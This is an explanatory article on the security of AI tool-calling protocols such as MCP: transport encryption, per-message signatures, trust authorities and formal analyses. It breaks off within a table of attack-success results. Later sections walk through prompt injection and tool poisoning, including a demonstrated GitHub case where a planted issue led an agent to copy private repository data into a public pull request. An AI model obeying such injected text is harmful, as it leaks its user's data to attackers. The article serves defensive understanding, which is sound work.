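# Security of tool-calling protocols that connect AI agents to external servers

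## How an agent calls a tool on another server, and what network security promises

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or changing a file. Tool-calling protocols standardise how that software communicates with the programs that carry out these actions, so a developer can write one program for, say, a company calendar and many different agents can use it. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), launched by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024 and now overseen by the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

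Agents often call tools on servers that neither the user nor the agent's maker controls. The servers' replies go into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Engineers have known for decades how to send a message between computers without anyone else reading or altering it. Those methods still work when an agent is at one end, but they don't control what the message leads the agent to do.

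### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles: host, client, and server. The host is the application the user runs, which contains the language model and one or more clients. A client is the part of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with a server. A server is a program, local or remote, that offers tools and data to the agent. MCP's *Architecture overview* gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor creates one client when a user connects it to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when the user adds a server that reads files on the local disk.

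Each client talks to exactly one server, and the host coordinates all the clients. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and security policy, and the full conversation stays with the host. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers.

That isolation limits what a server can read much more than what it can influence, because the host gathers the tools from all connected servers into one registry and shows it to the model. Text from the error tracker and the file server can therefore end up in the same context. The protocol covers only the exchange of messages, not what the host does with its model after that.

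### The weather example

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, uses a weather service as its example. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list containing one tool, `get_weather`, with the explanation "Get current weather information for a location". The tool's input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts, specifies one text argument, the location, with the note "City name or zip code". The name, explanation and input schema together make up the tool description, which a server uses to present a tool to the model. The reply also includes a caching hint of 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can reuse the list for five minutes before requesting it again.

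The next step takes place inside the host, where the server can't observe it. The host adds the tool description to the model's context, alongside the conversation. If the user has asked whether to take a coat in New York, the model uses the question and the available descriptions to produce a call to `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. Its choice depends in large part on the wording of the descriptions.

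The client turns that choice into a second request, `tools/call`, which holds the tool's name and the argument. The server returns a short text: New York, 72°F, partly cloudy. The client passes the text to the model, and the model tells the user to leave the coat at home. (A server can also reply that it needs more information first. The client then repeats the call with the answer and, if the server supplied one, a `requestState`, a value the server hands to the client to return on a later request, so that the server need not remember the exchange.)

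Even in this harmless exchange, the server's operator wrote three pieces of text that reached the model: the explanation of the tool, the note on the location argument and the weather report. Error messages can reach it too, since clients should pass them to the model when a tool fails so that it can correct itself and try again. All of this is model-readable content, which means any text in a protocol message that enters the model's context and can influence its next action. That action may have nothing to do with the weather. For example, if the user has also connected an email server, the weather report is in the model's context when it decides whether to send an email.

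Model Context Protocol adds safeguards to this flow, though many of them are recommendations. A person should always be able to refuse a call. Clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and should validate results before passing them to the model. Servers must sanitise their outputs, but this rule helps little when the server's operator is malicious. Schema validation checks only the shape of the data, so if a weather report is supposed to be text, any text passes. In an earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that implementors must treat them with corresponding caution.

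### JSON-RPC and the two transports

The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for asking another program to run a procedure, written in the text format JSON. A request has an identifier, a method name such as `tools/call`, and usually some parameters. A response contains a result or an error and repeats the identifier to show which request it answers. The identifier has no security function. A notification has no identifier and gets no reply. In the current revision, only clients send requests, and servers send responses and notifications, according to the transport page, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

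A transport is the channel that carries these messages, and MCP has two standard ones. With stdio, short for standard input and output, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client writes one message per line to the server's input and reads the replies from its output. The messages don't cross a network, but the server runs on the user's computer with whatever access the operating system allows it.

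Streamable HTTP is the transport for remote servers. The server runs independently, offers a single web address and can serve many clients. The client sends each message as its own HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form, and the server replies with one JSON object or with a stream of events that ends in the final response. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* shows the weather call in this form, with Seattle in place of New York. HTTP headers above the JSON body repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool's name. Gateways, which sit between client and server, can use these headers to route, filter or log requests with less processing than if they had to open the body.

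### From a local connection to a stateless protocol

MCP identifies its versions by date, and the date changes only when a revision breaks compatibility with the previous one. The first version was 2024-11-05. The second, 2025-03-26, replaced an older web transport with Streamable HTTP. The third, 2025-06-18, focused on structured tool results, authorization, requests for user input during a call, and security guidance, according to Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). The fourth came out on 25 November 2025. The fifth and current version, 2026-07-28, made the largest changes.

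Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's designers had in mind a single application talking to a local server over stdio. The client and server opened a connection, completed a handshake and kept session state until the connection closed. Companies then began to run MCP servers as web services, with a load balancer spreading requests among many copies of a server. A client that had completed a handshake with one copy could not simply continue with another. Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a server could issue a session identifier that the client had to attach to every later request, and operators had to route the client back to the same copy or let all copies share a session store.

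The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the protocol-level session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it. In an example from the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a search that used to require an opening exchange and then a call tied to the session now takes a single request. *Versioning and Compatibility* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses "legacy" for versions that begin with a handshake (up to 2025-11-25) and "modern" for versions in which each request stands alone (from 2026-07-28). Some software supports both and can fall back from modern to legacy.

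Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers to infer a client's identity, capabilities or protocol version from previous requests, even on the same connection. The main consequence for security is that each request must include everything the server needs to check. State that lasts across calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser window, now needs an explicit identifier, which the model often passes from one call to the next.

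The maintainers plan to publish the next revision on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated in November.

Use of the protocol has grown quickly. Monthly downloads of its official software kits rose from roughly 90 million to more than 700 million in the year to November 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported in Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer one. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, but it doesn't give the January figure.

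Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. It connects agents to other agents, while MCP connects an agent to tools. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, and other agents use the card to decide whether to give it a task. As with MCP's tool descriptions, one party writes the card and another party's model may act on it, so much of what applies to those descriptions also applies to cards.

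### Authentication, integrity, replay, downgrade and failure

Message authentication proves that a message came from the holder of a given key and was not altered. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message and attaches it. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. Digital signatures provide the same proof with a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking, so the receiver does not need to hold a secret. With either method, the receiver needs a trustworthy record of who holds the key to link the message to a person or company.

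MCP clients and servers give their names and versions in their messages, but Model Context Protocol notes that these are self-reported and unverified, and advises implementers not to base security decisions on them.

Integrity is the narrower property that nobody has altered the data since some reference point, such as the moment of sending. It fails if someone changes 72°F to 27°F on the way, but it holds if the server sent the wrong figure because the thermometer was broken.

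In a replay attack, an attacker resends a recorded genuine message, and the receiver accepts it a second time or in a context it was not meant for. The attacker need not forge anything, because the message already carries a valid tag. Replaying a weather query does little harm, but replaying an order to transfer money may make the victim pay twice. The usual remedy is to include a nonce, a value used only once, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. A JSON-RPC identifier cannot serve as a nonce, because a client may reuse it after receiving the response.

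A downgrade happens when two sides use an older or weaker protocol version even though both support a stronger one. Anyone who can interfere with the opening messages has a motive to cause one, because the older version may lack a check that the newer one has.

A program fails closed if it stops when a security check is missing, fails or cannot be run, and fails open if it continues anyway. Failing closed can make a legitimate service unavailable, for example when its certificate expires, so developers are often tempted to let programs fail open.

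### What TLS gives a connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses, is the standard protection for a remote MCP server. Its current version, TLS 1.3, dates from 2018. A TLS connection opens with its own handshake, separate from the one that MCP dropped. The client sends the versions and encryption methods it supports, along with a new public value. The server replies with its choice, its own public value, a certificate for its domain name and a signature over the exchange so far. Each side combines the public values with its own private one to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out, and both derive the connection's keys from that secret. Each side also sends a check value that covers the whole handshake. If an attacker had removed the newest version from the client's list, the two sides' records of the exchange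 would differ and the connection would fail.

From then on, both sides encrypt everything they send, in records that each include an authentication tag. The tag depends on the record's contents and a running count of the records, so if someone alters, repeats or reorders a record, the check fails and the receiver closes the connection.

For the weather call, this means the client has reached a machine that holds the key for the domain it asked for. Nobody between the client and that machine can read "New York" or change the temperature in the reply. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted traffic cannot replay it in the same connection or in an ordinary new one, which would have different keys. An optional mode saves time by letting a returning client send data before the handshake has finished, but it weakens the protection against replay.

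A TLS certificate shows that the server's operator controls a domain name, but not that the operator is honest or competent. Almost anyone can register a domain and get a certificate for it within minutes. In its usual configuration, TLS identifies the server but not the client, so a server that needs to know who is calling must use another method, usually an access token. If a client sends the same order twice, TLS treats both messages as valid. TLS also protects data only in transit, so once the client has decrypted the weather report, nothing attached to the text shows a third party where it came from.

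The stdio transport does not use TLS. It relies on the operating system to keep programs separate, and the user is dealing with whichever program the client started.

### Three adversaries

How much these guarantees are worth depends on the attacker. Three kinds matter for tool-calling protocols, and they differ in what they control.

The network adversary sits on the path between client and server, for instance by running a wireless access point or an internet provider. This attacker can read, delay, drop, alter and inject traffic, but has no keys and has not compromised either end. In the weather call, the attacker would try to learn the user's location or change the reply. A correct TLS connection prevents both, so the attacker can do little more than block the traffic and observe its size and timing.

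The server adversary runs a server that the user has connected to, or has broken into one. This attacker can use the server's keys, either legitimately or by theft, and writes the tool descriptions and results. Every message from such a server is authentic and intact in the technical sense, and TLS keeps anyone else from tampering with it in transit. An attack in which the server adversary puts text meant for the model into a tool description is called tool poisoning.

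The content adversary has the least access of the three. This attacker can only write text that an honest server will later fetch, such as a comment on a public web page, an email, or a bug report. The server sends the text to the client under its own valid keys, so the hostile text reaches the model even though every party to the exchange has behaved correctly. If the model then treats the text as an instruction, even though its source has no authority to instruct it, this is a prompt injection. Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's description. Experiments have shown that such text can steer agents.

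Classical network guarantees were designed mainly against the first of these adversaries. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published the standard formal model of this attacker, who can intercept and alter any message but cannot break the encryption. Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver's 2003 guidelines for writers of internet standards grant the attacker nearly complete control of the communication channel, but generally assume that the computers at its two ends are uncompromised. Under that assumption, it makes sense for the guarantees to end at delivery, because an honest sender's message is safe once it has arrived unaltered.

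Computer security as a whole has never relied on that assumption alone. Browsers run code from untrusted sites in a sandbox, and careful programmers have long kept text typed into a web form separate from the commands they send to a database. These defences work because the author of an ordinary program can enforce a boundary between data and instructions. A weather app that expects a temperature reads a number and ignores or rejects anything else. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the weather report as text in one context, and no equally dependable boundary separates the text it should obey from the text it should only take into account.

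In a real deployment, one attacker may hold more than one of these positions. For example, a company may route all its agents' traffic through a gateway, which ends the TLS connection from the client and opens a new one to the server. The gateway therefore handles all requests and results unencrypted. An attacker who breaks into it can read and rewrite messages, which TLS is meant to stop a network adversary from doing, while both connections still appear valid to the client and the server.

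## Authenticating each message

### Where TLS protection ends

TLS protection ends where a connection ends, and every component after that point has to trust what the previous one gives it. A weather server behind a company gateway can check its own connection to the gateway, but it cannot verify that the gateway passed on the client's "New York" unchanged. In many data centres, TLS also ends at a load balancer, which decrypts incoming requests and passes them to the program that handles them.

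*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same gap in the relays that many developers place between an agent and the company that runs its language model. TLS authenticates each hop, but nothing proves who wrote the text that arrives. A dishonest relay doesn't need to break encryption, because the user has authorised it to read the traffic. The paper cites an earlier survey of 428 such relays, in which nine injected code into responses and 17 accessed credentials that the survey's researchers had planted. Those relays carried model traffic, but an MCP gateway holds the same position between client and server.

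The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not close this gap, because it defines no signature for its messages. The names that clients and servers report for themselves are no substitute, since they are meant for display, logging and debugging. An access token shows the server that a request came with a valid credential, but an ordinary token does not depend on the message's contents, so it stays valid if a gateway changes the city in the request.

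### What the NSA recommends

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to add the missing protection themselves. In its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the agency observes that MCP relies on TLS, cannot enforce or verify encryption, and cannot itself detect an altered message. For sensitive messages, it suggests putting a cryptographic signature inside the JSON payload, so that the signature stays with the message through every gateway. Messages should also carry an expiry time and data that lets the receiver recognise a duplicate, since messages in distributed systems can arrive late or twice even without an attacker.

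For this advice, the sheet refers developers to the session management chapter of the Application Security Verification Standard. The standard comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used guidance on securing web applications. In line with OWASP's guidance, NSA recommends cryptographically binding each request to its time and context, to prevent tampering, deliberate replay and accidental repetition. MCP has since dropped its protocol-level sessions, so developers now have to apply this advice to individual requests.

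The sheet doesn't specify a signature algorithm, a message format or an authority to vouch for keys, so two organisations could both follow it and still be unable to check each other's messages.

### The MCPS draft

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) had proposed a common format two months earlier. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF's status page lists the March version as an individual draft with no intended status as a standard. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, posted a revision in August with "Standards Track" as its intended status, which expresses the author's aim. Neither the IETF nor the MCP project has adopted MCPS as a standard.

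The proposal adds a field called `mcps` to MCP's messages and leaves the existing fields unchanged. Software that doesn't support MCPS can ignore the new field. Each client and server has an "agent passport", a signed record that links its public key to a name, an expiry date and an origin. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, such as `https://api.example.com:443`. A client must reject a server's passport if the origin differs from the address the client connected to. A client's passport names the server it may contact, so an agent that uses five servers at different addresses needs five passports.

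The `mcps` field turns an ordinary message into what Sharif calls a signed envelope. The field contains the identifier of the sender's passport, the time, a nonce and a signature over all of these and the message. The time and the nonce let the receiver reject old or repeated messages.

A tool's author, who may not be the server's operator, can add a separate signature to the tool's description. The signature covers the tool's name, explanation and input schema, and the author's origin, if given. It has to include the explanation because tool poisoning mostly targets that text, and changes to it wouldn't invalidate a signature over the schema alone. Clients can also store a fingerprint of each description and compare it on later connections.

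Part of the MCPS design still assumes a legacy version of MCP. The client and server exchange passports during the opening `initialize` handshake, then sign a hash of the exchange to confirm that they both saw the same messages. Modern versions of MCP have no such handshake, so MCPS would need another way to deliver passports to work with them.

### Signing and verifying the weather call

Here is the call to `get_weather`, in the simpler form that legacy versions use:

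```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  }
}
```

A signature algorithm works on bytes, and the same JSON data can be encoded as different bytes. *AEX* (2026), a design for signing the responses of language-model services, mentions differences in whitespace, field order and number formatting. For example, Node.js writes the number 1.0 as `1`, while Python writes it as `1.0`. A gateway that reads a message and writes it out again may change the bytes without changing the data, and a signature over the original bytes would then fail.

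The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way to write any given data. MCPS uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an existing specification that sorts the fields, removes whitespace between them and fixes the spelling of numbers and text. The weather call becomes:

```json
{"id":2,"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"tools/call","params":{"arguments":{"location":"New York"},"name":"get_weather"}}
```

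The client hashes this line with SHA-256, which gives a 256-bit fingerprint. Any change to the line gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two lines with the same one. The client then builds a small JSON object from the fingerprint, a fresh random nonce, its passport identifier and the current time. It also puts this object into canonical form, then signs it with its private key and attaches the `mcps` field, which adds about 280 bytes.

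An earlier version of the scheme placed the whole canonical message inside the object, where it had to be escaped as text. JSON libraries escape text differently, so Sharif replaced the message with its fingerprint.

When the call arrives, the server works through these checks:

1. It confirms that the `mcps` field is complete, that the time is recent and that it has not seen the nonce before.
2. It looks up the passport and checks its expiry date and origin. At the strictest trust level it also checks that the issuer has not revoked the passport.
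3. It works out how far it trusts the passport's issuer and compares the result with the minimum it requires.
4. It removes the `mcps` field, puts the rest of the message into canonical form and computes the fingerprint again.
5. It rebuilds the small object and checks the signature with the public key in the passport.
6. If everything matches, it stores the nonce and accepts the call.

If any check fails, the server must reject the message. A gateway can rearrange the fields without invalidating the signature, because the canonical form stays the same. But if the gateway changes "New York" to "Newark", the fingerprint changes and the signature check fails. The server signs its reply in the same way, and the client checks that signature against the server's passport.

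The signature covers the complete message, so even a harmless change invalidates it. For example, MCP messages can carry tracing data that helps operators follow a request through their systems, and a gateway that added this data after signing would invalidate the signature. Luo and colleagues found that signing the full payload causes legitimate traffic to be rejected. In their scheme for model responses, the provider signs only the fields that determine what the agent will do. In tests on a widely used relay, the agent's side rejected every altered response and no legitimate ones, and the scheme added a delay equal to 0.0167% of the model's response time. Signing fewer fields requires correctly choosing which ones matter, which is harder in MCP because the model may act on any text in a result.

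Gateways cause a second difficulty for MCPS. Taken literally, the origin rule makes a client that connects to `gateway.example` reject the passport of a weather server at a different address behind the gateway. An optional setting also ties each signature to one TLS connection, which stops a relay from forwarding signed messages. A company gateway that ends the TLS connection is such a relay, so its operator would have to leave this setting off.

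### Shared keys and key pairs

A message authentication code is the cheaper alternative to a signature. The usual kind, HMAC, mixes a secret key K into a hash function H:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here m is the message, a and b are fixed padding values, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. Computing and comparing these codes takes very little time. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension that protects its messages this way.

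The drawback is that anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. If the weather server and the client share a key, an outsider cannot tell from a stored reply which of them wrote it. A gateway that needs to check messages has to hold the key too, and could then forge them. A server with a thousand clients has to guard a thousand secrets, and a thief who copies its key store can impersonate every client.

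Public-key signatures avoid this by separating the two abilities. MCPS uses ECDSA, a standard algorithm based on points on a curve. Everyone knows a starting point G, whose multiples repeat after n steps. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Computing Q from d is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly recover d from Q. To sign a hash z, the sender chooses a secret number k for this one signature, takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes

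s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). The receiver computes the point s⁻¹zG + s⁻¹rQ. Since Q = dG, this equals s⁻¹(z + rd)G, which is kG, so its x-coordinate must match r. If someone has altered the message, z changes and the calculation gives a different point. Checking the signature doesn't require d, so gateways, auditors and courts can do it without being able to forge one.

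If (r, s) is a valid ECDSA signature for a message, then so is (r, n − s). An attacker can therefore produce a second version of a signed message that has different bytes but still passes verification. MCPS requires senders to use the smaller of s and n − s, and receivers must recognise repeats by the nonce instead of comparing whole messages.

### Signatures in the HTTP headers

MCPS puts its signature in the JSON, but developers could also use HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. The sender lists the parts of the HTTP request that the signature covers, such as the method, the address and selected headers. To cover the body, the sender adds a header containing a hash of the body and signs that header. The signature can also include a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce.

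RFC 9421 is a finished standard that any web service can use. It can protect the headers, which a signature inside the JSON does not cover. According to *PCM* (2026), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which connects agents to one another, combines RFC 9421 with a time limit and a store of past nonces.

Putting the signature in the HTTP headers suits MCP less well. The stdio transport has no HTTP headers, so local servers cannot use this method. The hash also covers the exact bytes of the body, so a gateway that rewrites the JSON invalidates the signature even if the data stays the same. For this reason, Luo and colleagues rejected the method for relays. They also point out that a relay can remove the signature, and the receiver will detect this only if it expects one. The same is true of signatures in the JSON.

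A company that controls every gateway on the path could reasonably choose RFC 9421. A signature in the JSON works better when messages pass through other people's software or when someone needs to verify logged messages later.

### Who vouches for a key

A signature check shows only that a message matches a certain public key. The receiver also needs a reason to believe the key belongs to the weather company. In MCPS, a "trust authority" signs passports, much as a certificate authority signs certificates for websites. Any organisation can run a trust authority, and an authority can delegate to others. The receiver then follows a chain of up to five intermediate passports until it reaches an authority it already trusts.

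The draft defines five trust levels. A passport that an agent has signed for itself counts as level 0, the same as having no MCPS protection, whatever level it lists. At level 2, the receiver must already hold the authority's root key. Level 3 requires signed tool descriptions, and the authority must have checked that the holder controls the web address. At level 4, the authority must also have audited the agent's security, and the receiver must check for revocation in real time.

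Receivers can get an authority's public key from a configuration file or download it over HTTPS. If they download it, they rely, as browsers do, on TLS and on having the right domain name. MCPS then uses the key to protect later messages against a dishonest gateway. Browsers come with a list of certificate authorities that their makers have vetted, but the draft provides no such list for agents, so each organisation has to choose which authorities to trust.

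Keys also get stolen, and a thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's until the authority revokes the passport. Under the draft, an authority can answer queries about a single passport or publish a signed list of revoked passports, which clients refresh every five minutes by default. The receiver must get the address for these checks from the authority or from its own settings, because the party being checked could otherwise supply the address of a service that approves everything. An agent that replaces a stolen key includes a hash of the old key in its new passport, so the authority can find and revoke every passport that used the old key.

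A thief who obtains an authority's own key can do much more damage, because the thief can issue passports in anyone's name. Sharif compares this to the compromise of a certificate authority and recommends keeping such keys in tamper-resistant hardware.

### What a valid signature proves

If a signed weather report passes all the client's checks, the signature shows that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly these fields and values, and that nobody has changed them since. If the client trusts the authority behind the passport, the passport also shows which web address that authority linked to the key. The time and the nonce show that the message is recent and that this client has not accepted it before.

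None of this makes the report true or safe to give to a model. The server signs whatever it sends, including a wrong temperature, hostile text from a web page or a poisoned tool description. Sharif acknowledges this and warns developers not to take a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Signed software has the same limit. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a signature proves who published the exact bytes but doesn't show what they do when they run.

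Signatures on requests have a similar gap, because the client signs a call after the model has produced it. If hostile text leads the model to send an email the user never asked for, the client signs that call with the same key as any other, and the email server accepts the signature as valid. ANP's specification states that authentication alone does not imply authority to do business.

Some designs attach evidence of permission to messages. In an example from *PCM*, a message includes a grant that a user called Alice approved, which covers one order with a limit of 20,000 and lasts an hour. The receiver can check the request against those terms without relying on the sender. This limits what a misled agent can do, though Alice may have approved the grant based on false information. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the same weakness. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the information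 behind a correctly signed purchase may be untrustworthy.

Signatures are still useful after something goes wrong. If a weather report turns out to contain hostile text, a stored copy shows which key signed it, and the server's operator cannot blame the gateway. The NSA recommends that logs record the identities involved in each call and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Sharif adds that such records may have legal consequences and may conflict with privacy rules, so operators need to decide how long to keep them.

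### What formal analyses verify

Before relying on a security protocol, researchers often build a mathematical model of it and search for runs in which an attacker wins. Tamarin is a leading tool for this work. As *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains, it represents messages as abstract terms and cryptographic operations as function symbols, with equations that define how they behave. For a signature, the central equation is

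verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true,

where m is the message, sk the private key and pk(sk) the matching public key. The attacker can intercept and recombine terms but cannot derive sk from pk(sk). A typical authentication property is that whenever the client accepts m as coming from the server, the server did send m. Tamarin can prove this for any number of sessions and messages.

In such a model, m is only a symbol, so the proof is the same whether m stands for "72°F" or a hostile instruction. This simplification is sensible when the receiver is an ordinary program, but it leaves out how text can change an agent's next action.

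Formal work on agent protocols began only recently. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) found that no study had yet produced a fully formal threat model of MCP. Two larger analyses later that year covered more than the authentication of single messages.

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied the Agent2Agent protocol. With help from a language model, they turned its specification into 929 formal statements and then into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the state machine for attacks by participants who follow every rule, with all optional safeguards switched on, including signed agent cards. They confirmed 11 weaknesses. One is that agents prove their identity only to the next agent, so the last agent in a chain cannot verify who started the task. Another is that a signed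 card can contain false claims about an agent's skills. Experts rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses that the method proposed, so its output needs human checking. The researchers reported the two most severe weaknesses to the protocol's maintainers and are working with them on fixes.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) examines five protocols, including MCP, Agent2Agent and ANP. It translates each specification into TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to another. A program called a model checker then explored the possible sequences of up to 12 operations, looking for one that broke a security rule. Of the 55 combinations of 11 checks and five protocols, 35 revealed a gap, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. MCP was the only protocol to fail the check on message format and integrity.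 It also failed the check on binding identities, which Agent2Agent and ANP passed.

Agent2Agent's pass is compatible with the weakness that Lotfi and colleagues found. The two teams examined different versions and asked different questions, and a protocol can correctly identify the two ends of one connection while failing to identify who started a longer chain.

Zheng and colleagues also combined the protocols in eight pairings and tested 43 rules that should hold across the boundary between them. The model checker found violations of 30 of them. One pairing joined ANP, which verifies identities with cryptographic keys, to MCP. Three of the four rules for that pairing failed, and the paper summarises the result as "identity ≠ content safety". No specification assigned responsibility for securing the link between protocols.

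These figures do not measure how often real systems fail. The researchers wrote many of the rules themselves because the specifications lacked them, and they classify failures of those rules as design gaps instead of violations. Their models are small and cover MCP before the July revision. Passing within 12 operations does not prove that a rule always holds.

The study treats message contents differently from Tamarin. It assumes transport security and gives the attacker the usual control over messages, plus the ability to place instructions in tool results, web pages and messages from other agents. The model records that untrusted content has entered the agent's context and allows that this content may lead to a later tool call. It does not represent the wording of the instructions or estimate how often a language model would follow them. The model checker then searches for a rule that would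 prevent the harmful call, such as one that stops web content from authorising access to a local file.

MCP requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but the official software development kit did not sanitise them, and all five hostile test texts passed through it unchanged. Signing the messages would not have blocked these texts, because a valid signature confirms only that a message arrived as the server sent it.

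## Authentic messages that carry hostile instructions

### The GitHub case

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how much damage such text can do even when none of the servers involved is malicious. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents connected to the official MCP server of GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. The researchers set up an account with one public repository, which held the code of a small game, and several private repositories.

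On GitHub, anyone can post an issue, typically a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers took the attacker's part and posted an issue that contained a prompt injection. The rest took four steps:

1. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
2. The client called the GitHub server, which returned the issues, including the attacker's.
3. The model treated the attacker's text as an instruction, and the agent read the private repositories through the same server.
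4. The agent copied what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where the attacker could read it.

The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Message authentication would not have prevented this, because every message came from GitHub's server or the user's own client. The agent also stayed within the user's permissions, since users may read their own private repositories and write to their own public ones. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that in MCP generally, injected instructions can steer a model without appearing to violate access controls.

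Claude Desktop, the host in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop monitoring the calls. The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time and had extensive safety training.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the case an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. This kind of leak requires all three, and GitHub's server provided all of them on its own.

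Many other tools return text that strangers can write. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists documents, web pages, database records and emails as possible carriers of hostile instructions. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used 95 tools in which researchers had confirmed a path from untrusted text to the model. Some of these paths ran through fields that look harmless, such as pull request titles and user profile biographies. Hostile text could reach a model through these tools, but the count does not measure how often a model would obey it.

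GitHub added two protections to its server in December 2025. By default, the server now removes hidden text, such as invisible characters and unsafe HTML, from issues and pull requests (GitHub, 2025). This stops instructions that a human reader would not notice, but it leaves visible ones in place. An optional "Lockdown mode" limits what the server returns from public repositories to content from people with push access, meaning the right to change the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) records a fault in this mode. When one server process handled several users, it used the first user's credentials to look up who was trusted.

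In July 2026, Noma Security demonstrated the same kind of leak in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that automates repository tasks with AI. A single public issue could make the feature disclose data from private repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The affected workflow was misconfigured, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) points out.

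### How one server influences another

The GitHub attack needed only one server. When a host connects to several servers, a result from one can lead to calls to the others. For example, a weather report containing hostile instructions could cause the agent to send an email. Nothing in the request to the email server shows that the weather report prompted it.

Data can travel the other way too. If the model includes part of an email in its next call to the weather server, that server's operator receives the text, even though the two servers are not connected. NSA warns that the client can expose one server's information to another in this way.

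Credentials can cross trust boundaries without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) ran five models on 147 tasks that involved several servers and found that this happened while the agents were doing exactly what users had asked. In one example, an agent moving a project to a new directory also copies the secret keys in its configuration files.

Legacy versions of MCP also gave servers a more direct route to the model through a feature called sampling. A server could send the client a prompt for the host's model to answer, and could give that prompt the "user" role, which normally marks the user's own words. *Breaking the Protocol* examined three hosts, Claude Desktop and the coding tools Cursor and Continue, and found that none of them showed users which prompts had come from a server. Since the July 2026 revision, servers can no longer send unsolicited sampling requests, but hosts still have to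 keep a server's text separate from the user's.

### Measuring the protocol's effect

Maloyan and Namiot's *Breaking the Protocol*, from January 2026, tried to measure how much MCP itself adds to the problem, using 847 attack scenarios. The researchers adapted 312 of them from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 new ones for sampling and cross-server influence. They used four ordinary servers, for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and built a fifth to exercise unusual parts of the protocol. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

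The researchers also had the agents call the same tools directly, without MCP, using the same attack texts and prompting approach and matching the network delays. They then compared attack success rates, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column below shows the results with AttestMCP, the extension they propose.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
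|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in fetched content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
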